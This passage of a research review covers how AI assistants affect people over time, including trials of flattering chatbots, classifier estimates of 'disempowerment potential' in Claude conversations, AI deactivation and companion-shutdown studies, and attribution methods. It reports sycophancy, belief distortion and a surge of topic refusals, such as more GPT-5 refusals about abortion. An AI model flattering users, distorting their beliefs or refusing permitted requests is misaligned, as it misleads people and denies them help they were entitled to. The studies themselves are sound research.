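In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in 1,364 people over three weeks. They assigned each person to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day.

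At the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70). But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt no less understood by them, and showed no significant difference in intellectual humility. The evidence so far shows a change in how people felt about their relationships, but does not show that they withdrew from them.

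The measured effect of sycophancy depends on what it is compared with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral chatbot. This seems at odds with the results of Cheng and colleagues, but in one of their experiments, which used invented conflicts, the comparison response agreed with the community that the user was wrong. Some of the difference between groups in that experiment may therefore have come from this criticism as well as from the flattery in the sycophantic response.

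People may choose a more flattering chatbot when left to decide for themselves. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to value its objectivity.

### Inferring agency from conversations

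Sharma and colleagues searched for loss of agency in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations. One model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for the potential to distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values.

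The researchers call this "disempowerment potential", because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next. The most common severe form, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Less serious cases were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

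Signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers found evidence of a user adopting a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of a user acting against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss many cases, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

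False alarms could inflate the estimates. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 conversations are severe and a classifier finds 45 of them. If it also flags 30 of the other 99,950 by mistake, 30 of the 75 severe cases it reports will be wrong. When the researchers checked the classifier, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. But a classifier can meet that standard and still rate moderate cases as severe, so the researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

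A classifier meant to detect users who treated the AI as an authority over them, for instance by calling it "Master", also flagged users who made the AI call *them* "Master" and users who used such language in role play. Classifiers can easily misread conversations in this way because the same words can have different meanings.

The absence of such words is no more reliable, because people may have a psychological problem without ever mentioning it, as Mitchell and colleagues note. They describe predictions of mental states from text as weak approximations that apply only in particular contexts. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people also revealed more about themselves when typing than when speaking, perhaps because others could not overhear them. A company that introduced voice chat might therefore record fewer signs of distress even if no one felt better.

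The same problem affects trends. Among conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more comfortable confiding in Claude, or whether the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This held even when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but they gave a thumbs-up less often when they had acted against their values, which they tended to regret. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, using the model to choose among up to 32 candidates did not much change the share of disempowering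 responses. On this evidence, preference training may not cause such responses, but it does not reliably reduce them.

### From weeks to years

A short trial can show that an AI system causes a change and which version of it causes more, but not what happens to that change over years. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, found a difference of 0.19 points in social satisfaction after three weeks. That final measurement is consistent with three possibilities. The difference could keep growing at the same rate, but it would then exceed three points after a year, which is hard to believe on a seven-point scale. It could have already levelled off and stay at 0.19, or it could vanish if it came from the novelty of the chatbot.

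Measuring repeatedly during a trial can show whether an effect grows over time. In the same study, the shift in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and then persisted, while the feeling of being understood by the chatbot kept growing. A forecast that assumed both grow steadily would be wrong about the first, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the second would continue to grow.

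Short studies can miss harm when a skill fades slowly. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose early on while their expertise gradually eroded. A four-week trial of the same doctors might have recorded only the productivity gains.

They can also make harm look worse than it is. Someone who has just lost access to an assistant may perform badly for ten minutes and then recover. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasted until the next day. Measuring how much practice people need to regain their former level would be useful, because a loss that takes an afternoon to reverse matters less than one that takes a year.

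Mitchell and colleagues note that people drop out of longer trials and may behave differently if they know researchers are recording them. If people who dislike a chatbot leave and those who are attached to it stay, average dependence will appear to rise even if no one becomes more dependent. The AI that people use also changes, so researchers who began a five-year trial with GPT Base would by now be studying a product that hardly anyone uses.

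Researchers can reduce some of these difficulties by asking existing users to stop for a while, or by combining a long trial with several tests. For a year, a school could randomly give some classes an AI assistant that supplies answers and others an AI tutor that gives hints. It could test both groups without AI each term and again after the summer holiday, when the shock of losing the assistant had passed. If the classes given answers were still behind in the autumn, and remained behind after a few weeks of ordinary practice, that would be much better evidence of lasting dependence than any of the present trials provide.

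## Attributing an effect to a particular AI system

Suppose petitions have become more alike since people began writing them with AI. The cause could be AI in general, one product, one version of that product's model, or one behaviour, such as opening every petition with the same kind of sentence. Attribution means working out how much of the effect each one caused. Developers need to know this because the remedy depends on the cause. They can train a behaviour out of their own models, but they can't change their competitors' products.

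To attribute an effect, a researcher needs a comparison in which the suspected cause changes and as little else as possible does.

| Suspected cause | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants in general | People who give up all assistants and people who keep them | Two weeks without AI |
| One product | Places that gain or lose it at different times | A writing tool that reached Australia late |
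| One model version | The same people before, during and after its withdrawal | A 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 |
| One behaviour | People randomly assigned to chatbots that differ only in that behaviour | Flattering and neutral chatbots |

Randomly assigning behaviours gives the clearest answers, as in the trials of flattering chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues. But outside researchers can rarely change how a commercial product behaves for some of its users, so much of the evidence from everyday use comes from the other designs.

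### Two weeks without any assistant

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The experiment ran between May and July 2026, and a browser extension blocked 36 assistant sites. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

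Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person, and the gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent working, emotional state or broader well-being. In 7.7% of written answers, people described turning to others for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

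The experiment measures the effect of AI assistants as a class, not of ChatGPT in particular, because the extension blocked ChatGPT's rivals too. Every participant was a ChatGPT user, but if the extension had blocked only ChatGPT, many would presumably have opened another assistant, and their loneliness might not have changed. The result also doesn't show which behaviour of the assistants, if any, caused the effect. Perhaps the assistants could have encouraged people to consult a colleague, or perhaps any tool that answers questions well removes a reason to phone a friend. OpenAI therefore could not tell from this experiment whether retraining its model would help.

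The effect is small, and several features of the study make it less certain. Participants knew which group they were in. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, who could earn a bonus of $80 rather than $5.71. The researchers could detect forbidden messages to ChatGPT from any device, but they relied on participants to report using other assistants on a phone. Undetected use would probably make the effect look smaller than it was.

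These people also gave up AI while almost everyone they knew kept it. Someone who phones a friend for a recipe benefits from the call but doesn't get one in return, because the friend still asks a chatbot. If a whole town gave up AI, people would both make and receive such calls, and the effect on loneliness could be larger than an experiment on scattered individuals would show.

### Losing one product or one version

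Governments have sometimes blocked access to a popular model for reasons unrelated to how its users were doing. In 2023, for example, Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using the public activity of 88,022 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. During the ban, output in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries, and developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

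An earlier study of the same ban compared the four days before and after it began, and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work. Both results could be right, since software projects take weeks and people may finish what they have started before the loss of a tool affects them. However, a longer window leaves more time for other events in Italy to affect the results. Some Italians may also have switched to other AI tools or used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. That would have hidden part of the effect, but Bonabi and colleagues concluded from further checks that it made little difference.

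In June 2026, a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used it in the three days between its release and the suspension, and measured the share of their proposed code changes that a project accepted within a week. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to each change naming the model that helped write it, so Hua could see which model people were using. The share of changes naming Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, and about three-quarters named Opus 4.8 instead.

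Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3) relative to that of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. This is the effect of having Fable 5 instead of the next-best model. The study can't measure the effect of AI as a whole on programmers, because almost everyone in it used AI.

This outcome does not fully support the claim in the title of Hua's paper. Projects had accepted about 93% of these developers' changes before Fable 5 came out, so the acceptance rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers who wrote the changes had themselves accepted 95% of those that were accepted. A better model could have produced better code without changing the acceptance rate.

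Hua's second analysis shows why it helps when users don't choose the date of a change. It covers five ordinary upgrades, which developers adopted when they liked. Acceptance rates fell by 0.9 points after developers switched, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the share of changes these developers made in their own projects also rose from 64% to 75%, so a difference in results could have come from the work instead of the model. The same kind of self-selection affects the last part of the suspension study, because only 27% of changes named Fable 5 once it returned, and the developers decided which ones.

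### When an AI companion disappears

Companies also change or withdraw AI companions, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 such events that occurred between February 2023 and May 2026. The companion app Soulmate closed, Replika removed erotic role-play, and Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat.

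For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments in Reddit communities about the products. They used an interrupted time series, fitting a trend to the 90 days before each event and checking whether the outcome departed from it over the 14 days afterwards. Three other communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, helped account for changes across Reddit.

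After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, although the 95% interval for the second figure included no change. When a disruption removed or severely restricted something users relied on to maintain the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 46% more than after milder disruptions. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

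These figures measure the effect of losing a companion, not of having one. Distress could rise either because the companion was good for people or because they had become dependent on it. The result also doesn't contradict the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, because their participants were volunteers who mostly used AI for practical tasks and knew they would get it back.

Reddit posts may not accurately reflect how individuals feel. After a shutdown, upset users may post more while contented ones leave, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody becomes more distressed. The choice of events may also exaggerate the effect, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost the companion entirely or there was evidence that they had reacted badly. Their results therefore can't show how people respond to a typical update.

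The dates of some changes were uncertain because companies introduced them gradually or without notice, and sometimes several changes happened at the same time. For instance, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, so users who complained may have missed the old model, disliked the new one, or both.

### One writing tool in four countries

A delayed launch avoids some of these problems because people in one place get a product while similar people elsewhere wait for it. Change.org, a website for online petitions, introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. People in the United States, Britain and Canada all had it from 2 October 2023, but Australians got it eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used this gap to estimate the tool's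 effects.

They measured how similar the petitions from each country were in each week, using mean pairwise cosine similarity. A before-and-after comparison in the three countries with the tool would have been misleading, because petitions might have been growing more alike anyway. The researchers therefore subtracted the change in Australia over the same period. This method is called difference-in-differences:

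$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{with tool}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{Australia}}$$

Suppose similarity rose from 0.240 to 0.306 in the countries with the tool and from 0.240 to 0.250 in Australia. The rise of 0.066 includes both the tool's effect and the effect of everything else that changed. The Australian rise of 0.010 is an estimate of the effect of those other changes, so the tool's estimated effect is 0.056.

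Those four country figures are invented, but 0.056 is the effect that Corpus and colleagues found, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.063. Before the tool, average weekly similarity was 0.240, so this is a rise of about 23%. With many weeks and several countries, they did the subtraction by fitting an equation:

$$Y_{ct} = \alpha_c + \lambda_t + \beta\,T_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

Here $Y_{ct}$ is the similarity in country $c$ in week $t$. The term $\alpha_c$ is the country's usual level, and $\lambda_t$ is the effect of anything that affected every country that week. $T_{ct}$ is 1 if the country had the tool that week and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the tool's effect. The last term is the remaining error.

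The calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the tool, similarity in the other three countries would have changed by the same amount as in Australia, even if the countries started at different levels. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because those three countries had the tool in late 2023.

The researchers checked whether the countries had followed similar trends before the launch, and found no significant difference for writing style and petition success. When they pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, they found no effect on these two measures, as they should have. They got similar results for both by comparing each country with a weighted mixture of Australia, New Zealand and India. The number of people writing petitions had followed different trends in different countries, so they used another method for that measure and found no significant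 change.

These checks can't rule out an event in Australia during the eleven weeks themselves. If a national controversy had led many Australians to write about the same thing, Australian petitions would have become more alike, and the estimate of the tool's effect would be too low. The researchers also added the similarity analysis after registering their study plan, so the plan gives less protection against them choosing a measure that happened to show an effect. The narrow interval and steady weekly results make chance an unlikely explanation.

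### What the petition study attributes, and to whom

The estimate is for access to the tool, whether or not a petition writer used it. By mid-December, a classifier labelled 68% of petitions as AI-generated in the countries with the tool, and 28% in Australia, which didn't have the tool. Some of the Australian labels were errors, since the classifier had flagged about 9% of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but other Australians were probably using general chatbots. The study therefore compares countries that have both chatbots and a built-in tool with a country that has only chatbots. If chatbots also make petitions more alike, the total effect of AI is larger than 0.056.

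OpenAI, which supplied the model, can't take all the credit or blame either. The tool also included Change.org's hidden instructions to the model and a form that asked for only a short description. When Change.org tested different instructions from April to September 2023, the style of petitions shifted sharply. The same model might have produced more varied petitions with a different form, such as one that asked how the problem had affected the writer personally.

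Change.org gave the tool to only some users during those tests, which could have allowed a direct comparison within each country. But the researchers didn't know which users had it, so they left those 26 weeks out of their estimates.

The tool did not make petitions more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (interval −6.4 to 1.3), and petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures. Yet raters found a sample of post-launch petitions better written and more persuasive than earlier ones. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may lack substance, that readers may suspect that AI wrote them, or that people may do less to promote a petition they didn't write.

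Competition could be another reason. Before the tool, better writing predicted success, perhaps because it showed that the campaigner was serious. It stopped predicting success once anyone could produce a polished petition. If petitions compete for the same readers, a tool can give its users an advantage that disappears when everyone uses it. The study can detect this kind of interference because it compares whole countries. An experiment that gave the tool to a few scattered writers might have found that it worked.

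The researchers also followed people who wrote two petitions. Those who gained access to AI in between had 25% lower odds of getting a comment on the second. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the odds fell by 34% for people who had access for both petitions.

### Comparisons that mislead

Researchers can avoid some interference by assigning whole groups to different systems. To find out whether an assistant makes students' essays more alike, for example, they could give it to every student in some schools and none in others. If they gave it to half of each class, those students would share its ideas with the other half, and the comparison would understate the assistant's effect. Whole-school assignment needs many schools, because each school counts as little more than a single observation if its students influence each other.

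The AI can also change during a study if, as Parikh and colleagues point out, a model update arrives between one measurement and the next. Personalisation also means that two people who use the same chatbot every day may receive very different treatment. An average effect then describes a mixture of versions, and a developer can't tell which of them to fix. Change.org kept its model and instructions constant during the eleven weeks, which is one reason the petition study is easier to interpret than most.

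Other events can coincide with the one under study. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) does not attribute its result to ChatGPT, because Google changed its search results in the same period. Google began to summarise answers, which gave people less reason to visit Reddit, but it also displayed Reddit discussions more prominently, which sent more people there. Post counts can't separate these influences.

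Even when someone acts within minutes of using an AI system, the system may not have caused the action. Suppose someone planning a trip looks at three hotel pages, asks a chatbot which neighbourhood is safest, then runs three searches. A study that measured only what happened after the chatbot's answer would attribute the searches to the chatbot, but the person was already planning the trip and might have run them anyway.

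Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, tested how much this matters using browsing records that people had agreed to share. They chose moments when people had been browsing just as actively as before a chatbot's answer, but no answer had arrived. Searches rose after these moments too, and the rise was 76% as large as the apparent effect of real answers.

Comparing each chatbot answer with moments of similar recent activity reduced the apparent effect from 2.87 extra searches an hour to 0.79. Even 0.79 may not be the true effect, because browsing records don't show what a person intended to do next. The overestimate arose mainly in busy periods, which accounted for only 4.5% of chatbot answers under the study's definition. When people had been inactive beforehand, searches did not rise after the comparison moments, which had no chatbot answer.

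The same mistake could affect a study of dependence. People may start using a chatbot heavily in the week before a deadline, and a researcher who measured stress from that week onwards could blame the chatbot for the stress. A date set by someone else, such as the day of Italy's ban, is much less likely to coincide with a stressful week for each user.

### Dividing a joint effect

Even perfect experiments can leave it unclear how much of an effect each AI system caused. Suppose assistants A and B would each cut the variety of a country's petitions by 10 points if it were the only one in use. Because they encourage people to write in similar ways, together they cut it by 12, so B adds only 2 points to A's effect.

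With both in use, removing either A or B would restore only 2 points, because the other would still cut variety by 10. If we held each company responsible only for what its withdrawal would restore, we would account for 4 of the 12 points. If we held each responsible for what its system would do alone, we would account for 20.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total by considering every order in which the systems could have arrived.

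| Order of arrival | Loss added by A | Loss added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 2 |
| B, then A | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

Each company gets 6, and the shares add up to 12. The shares would be unequal if B alone cut variety by only 4 points and the other figures stayed the same. A would then add 10 or 8 and B would add 4 or 2, giving shares of 9 and 3.

For any number of systems $n$, *MACIE* (2025), which applies the method to groups of AI agents, gives the formula

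$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a set of systems that excludes system $i$, and $v(S)$ is the loss of variety when only those systems are in use. The term in brackets is the change in that loss when $i$ is added. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the systems in $S$ arrive before $i$, and the sum covers every such set.

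The values of $v$ are hard to find. Two systems have four combinations, including neither, and an experiment could estimate the value for each by having separate groups of writers use no AI, only A, only B, or whichever of the two they liked. Ten systems have 1,024 combinations. *MACIE* reduces the work by sampling combinations at random, but nobody can test even one combination on a whole country. A claim that one company caused 9 of 12 points would therefore depend on a model of how people would behave if its rivals didn't exist.

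The shares also depend on what counts as a system. Suppose B's developer releases a near-copy of B, and an analyst counts it separately. The total effect on society is still 12 points and A has not changed, but A's share falls from 6 to about 4.7 because B or its copy now comes before A in more of the possible orders.

### From causes to responsibility

The right number depends on the decision. If A's developer acts alone, it can recover 2 points. A regulator that could make both companies change their products could recover all 12. The Shapley share of 6 is useful for dividing a cost, such as a fund to support local newspapers, but it doesn't predict the effect of any change to the products.

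The companies could use these numbers to excuse themselves. Suppose A and B overlap completely, so that together they also cut variety by 10. Removing either one would then restore no variety, and each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its system would make no difference. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) defines a causal responsibility gap as a case where a group is responsible for an outcome but no member is responsible individually. Its remedy is to measure the influence of groups as well as individuals. For A and B, that would mean estimating the effect of changing both at once.

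A causal share is also different from blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that moral responsibility is generally thought to depend on intention and knowledge as well as causation, and that Shapley values can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. A company with many users might have the largest share of a harm even if it took more care than its rivals. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a fair division should also consider what each party was able to do.

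Courts have begun to face this problem in cases about addictive design. On 25 March 2026, a California jury found Meta and Google's YouTube responsible for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), half of the $6 million was compensation and half was punishment, and Meta was to pay 70%.

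The plaintiff's lawyers had to prove that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm, according to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. A substantial factor need not be the only cause. This matters in cases like A and B's, where a court that asked only whether the harm would have happened without each company might clear them both.

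The 70% is a judgement about fault rather than a measurement, since no experiment could have compared the woman's life with and without Instagram. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) says the verdict, reached on the ninth day of deliberations, showed how hard it is to say how much of young people's distress social media causes. Her lawyers pointed to specific design features, which is closer to attributing harm to a behaviour than to a whole product. A loss of variety would be harder to bring to court because there may be no single person with an injury to prove.

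### Keeping a record of what models said

To judge whether an AI assistant influenced an election, a researcher in 2030 will need to know what it told people beforehand. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an August 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers will often be unable to find this out. Answers vary between requests and change when companies alter a model or its instructions, sometimes without announcing it. Many answers disappear when the user closes the page. The same model can respond differently in different products, and assistants increasingly tailor answers to what they remember about each user.

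Saving every conversation would not entirely solve this, even if privacy allowed it, because the records would not show how a model would have answered questions no one asked. Researchers often cannot run the old model again to find out. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that the most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o available from OpenAI dates from November 2024, although the company kept updating the model in ChatGPT after that. An update in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Unless someone saved enough of that version's answers at the time, researchers cannot measure how much more it flattered people than the previous version did.

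Metaxa and Engler propose asking a wide range of models the same questions every day or week and keeping the answers. Their own project, AI Watchman, does this weekly on hundreds of subjects. It found signs that GPT-4.1 refused more requests about Israel in August 2025, and that GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion the next month, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication. Refusals about abortion returned to normal a week later. These records don't show why refusals increased, but without them few people would have known about the increases.

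Such records could make new attribution studies possible. If one assistant began recommending a position on a tax while its rivals did not, researchers could compare how opinions changed among its users and among its rivals' users. The record would show when the assistant changed. Without it, a researcher might guess the date from when opinions began to move, which would make the result look stronger than it was.

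Regular test questions still miss part of what people experience. An account created for testing has no history, so its answers may differ from those a long-standing user receives, and a fixed list of questions may not include what people ask. Researchers would also need to know which version each group of people had, and when. The code changes that Hua studied include a simple record of this kind, a line naming the model. In a check of 200 changes, that line matched the project's more detailed records at least 96% of the time. For ordinary conversations, companies could publish when each version reached each country and the share of users who had it, without revealing what anyone said.

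## Projecting effects over years

Even a complete record of what assistants said covers only the past, and most experiments so far have lasted minutes or weeks, but a developer's choices today may affect people for a decade. Researchers therefore use mathematical models. They write equations for how people and AI influence each other, then calculate the long-run result. A model shows which assumptions lead to which outcomes. It can serve as a forecast only if someone measures the quantities in its equations and checks that the equations match how real people behave. Nobody has done that for the three models below.

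### An assistant anchored to the past

Personal assistants can build a picture of each user from past conversations. The Google DeepMind paper *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) examines what might happen if that picture becomes outdated as the world changes. Its main concern is value lock-in, when a person's or society's values stop adapting or become very hard to change.

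Imagine that, as a population ages, people do better if they give more weight to caring for relatives and less to long working hours. A user gradually learns this from experience, but the assistant still advises and plans according to what the user used to want. Let $E$ be the values that best suit present conditions, $V$ the user's values and $M$ the assistant's picture of them. The basic equations are

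$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V-M)$$

Here $w$ is how fast the user learns from conditions, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates that picture. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence on the user.

Now let conditions drift at a steady speed $v$. After a while the user and the assistant's picture also move at speed $v$, each some distance behind. The second equation then becomes $v = \lambda(V-M)$, so the picture trails the user by $v/\lambda$. The assistant therefore pulls the user back with a force of $\alpha v/\lambda$. Putting this into the first equation gives $v = w(E-V) - \alpha v/\lambda$, and so the user's lag is

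$$E - V = \frac{v(\alpha+\lambda)}{\lambda w}$$

The table uses the paper's default learning rate, $w = 0.05$. A lag of $40v$ means the user's values suit the conditions of 40 steps ago. The last column comes from solving the same equations for a single sudden change.

| Influence $\alpha$ | Updating speed $\lambda$ | Lag under steady drift | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
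| 0 | 0.1 | $20v$ | about 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | $40v$ | about 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $120v$ | about 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | $24v$ | about 16 |

The worst combination is strong influence and slow updating. Users may not notice the problem, because the gap between them and the assistant's picture of them is $v/\lambda$ however strong its influence. The picture therefore fits someone who is 120 steps behind as well as it would if they were 40 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, a population hit by a large, sudden change was still far behind 120 steps later, yet people kept using their assistants heavily.

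In the basic equations, however, users always catch up eventually after a single change, so the model produces long delays rather than values that stop moving. The real-world length of these delays is unknown because the model's steps have no specified duration. Forty steps would be less than six weeks if each were a day, and more than three years if each were a month. The model also uses chosen values of $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $w$ rather than estimates from data.

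In the model, more influence always does more harm because the assistant can only pull people towards their past. A real assistant might also tell people what has changed, which would raise $w$. The trials in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge suggest that this is possible. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1, doubling $w$ to 0.1 cuts the lag from $40v$ to $20v$, the same as with no assistant.

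### Whether keeping up is good

In the model, one set of values is best for each group under given conditions, and people are better off the closer they are to it. But people in the same conditions can reasonably disagree about how to weigh family against work. Conditions can also reward bad values. If a government began rewarding people for informing on their neighbours, someone who was slow to adapt would count as a failure in the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an anchor to the past might protect people when change is harmful.

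The same difficulty affects an extension in which institutions respond to what people value. There, anchored users slow down their institutions as well as themselves, which the paper calls double stagnation. If institutions close 5% of the gap between themselves and the population at each step, and the other parameters keep their defaults, society changes at a third of the speed that outside forces alone would produce, or a seventh with $\alpha = 0.5$. But even with no AI influence, society changes at only half the speed of outside forces alone, because institutions respond to people. This slowing could be called stagnation or democracy, depending on whether the outside forces are pushing in a good direction.

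The proposed remedy is for the assistant to reduce its influence when a user's values fall behind the best ones, and to update its picture of the user faster. The assistant can't observe the best values directly, so it would need some proxy for how far behind the user was. Rapid updating could also make its behaviour swing back and forth. An assistant that updated instantly would only reflect the user's latest view and have no independent influence. That is ideal in this model, but the experiments on flattering chatbots give reason to doubt it.

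Fast updating may also be harmful when an AI system learns from a whole population instead of one user. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a system that pools people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Some choice of training weights reliably improves learning across a wide range of settings if the system updates slowly enough, but no choice does if it updates too quickly.

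### Accepting good enough

In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, each personal assistant is anchored to its own user's past, so assistants alone do not make people alike. People become more alike when they influence each other strongly. If conditions favour +1 for one group and −1 for another, enough social influence draws both towards 0, which suits neither. In another extension of the model, values that a developer writes into every assistant also pull people towards a common centre.

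Texts can become more alike even if nobody's values change. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models people who know what they want but have limited time to explain it. A journalist might want an article with a particular political slant. The AI always produces something usable, and it has information about how tastes vary across the population. The more she explains, the closer the article comes to the one she would have written, but explaining takes effort. She can also write the article alone, which takes a fixed amount of time.

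People with common tastes accept the AI's first draft, those with less common tastes give it more guidance, and those with the most unusual tastes work alone. People with slight preferences see their work change most, because the first draft is close enough to accept but isn't what they would have written. When everyone uses the AI, the results vary less than people's tastes do.

The loss can grow if the next AI learns from these results. The AI's output is a weighted average of the user's message and the typical taste, and the weight on the message is

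$$k = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_U^2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance the AI expects in people's tastes and $\sigma_U^2$ measures how vague the message is. Let both equal 1 and let the typical taste be 0. Then $k$ is ½, and someone whose taste is at 2 gets a result of 1 on average. If everyone's messages are equally vague, the variance of the results is 0.5. An AI that learned from those results would expect less variety, so $k$ would fall to ⅓ and the same message would produce about 0.67. Over three generations, the variance of the results would fall to 0.5, 0.22 and 0.07, although people's tastes had not changed.

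This example assumes that people never explain themselves better and never give up on the AI. In simulations where people could choose how much to explain but had to use the AI, Castro and colleagues still found a "death spiral" of falling variety, though it was slower when explaining was easy. Letting people work alone prevents a permanent collapse. As the AI becomes more uniform, people with unusual tastes abandon it, and the work they do without it brings variety back into the training data. The AI then suits them better, so they return and the cycle can begin again.

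The remedy is to make it easier for people to say what they want. In Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023), Martin suggests that an AI could offer two contrasting versions instead of one. It could also ask a few questions before writing. Both would slow users down at first.

The spiral depends on each new AI learning entirely from what people produced with the previous one, but developers can choose other data. Wright and colleagues also found that the claims made by most model families became more varied over about three years, which fits poorly with the spiral. However, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in people's messages to chatbots after new versions of GPT came out. A feedback loop between people and AI might produce such drops, but they could also occur because a new version attracted different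 users or tasks.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

A programmer who works out how to fix an unusual bug may also publish an explanation that helps thousands of others. If an AI fixes the bug instead, the programmer loses little, but nobody publishes the explanation. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model based on this side effect of learning.

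In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People's effort produces both, but they put in effort only to help with their own case. The AI gives advice about the case and, in the basic version, adds nothing to general knowledge, which gradually goes out of date. More accurate advice therefore helps people now but reduces the effort that keeps general knowledge up to date.

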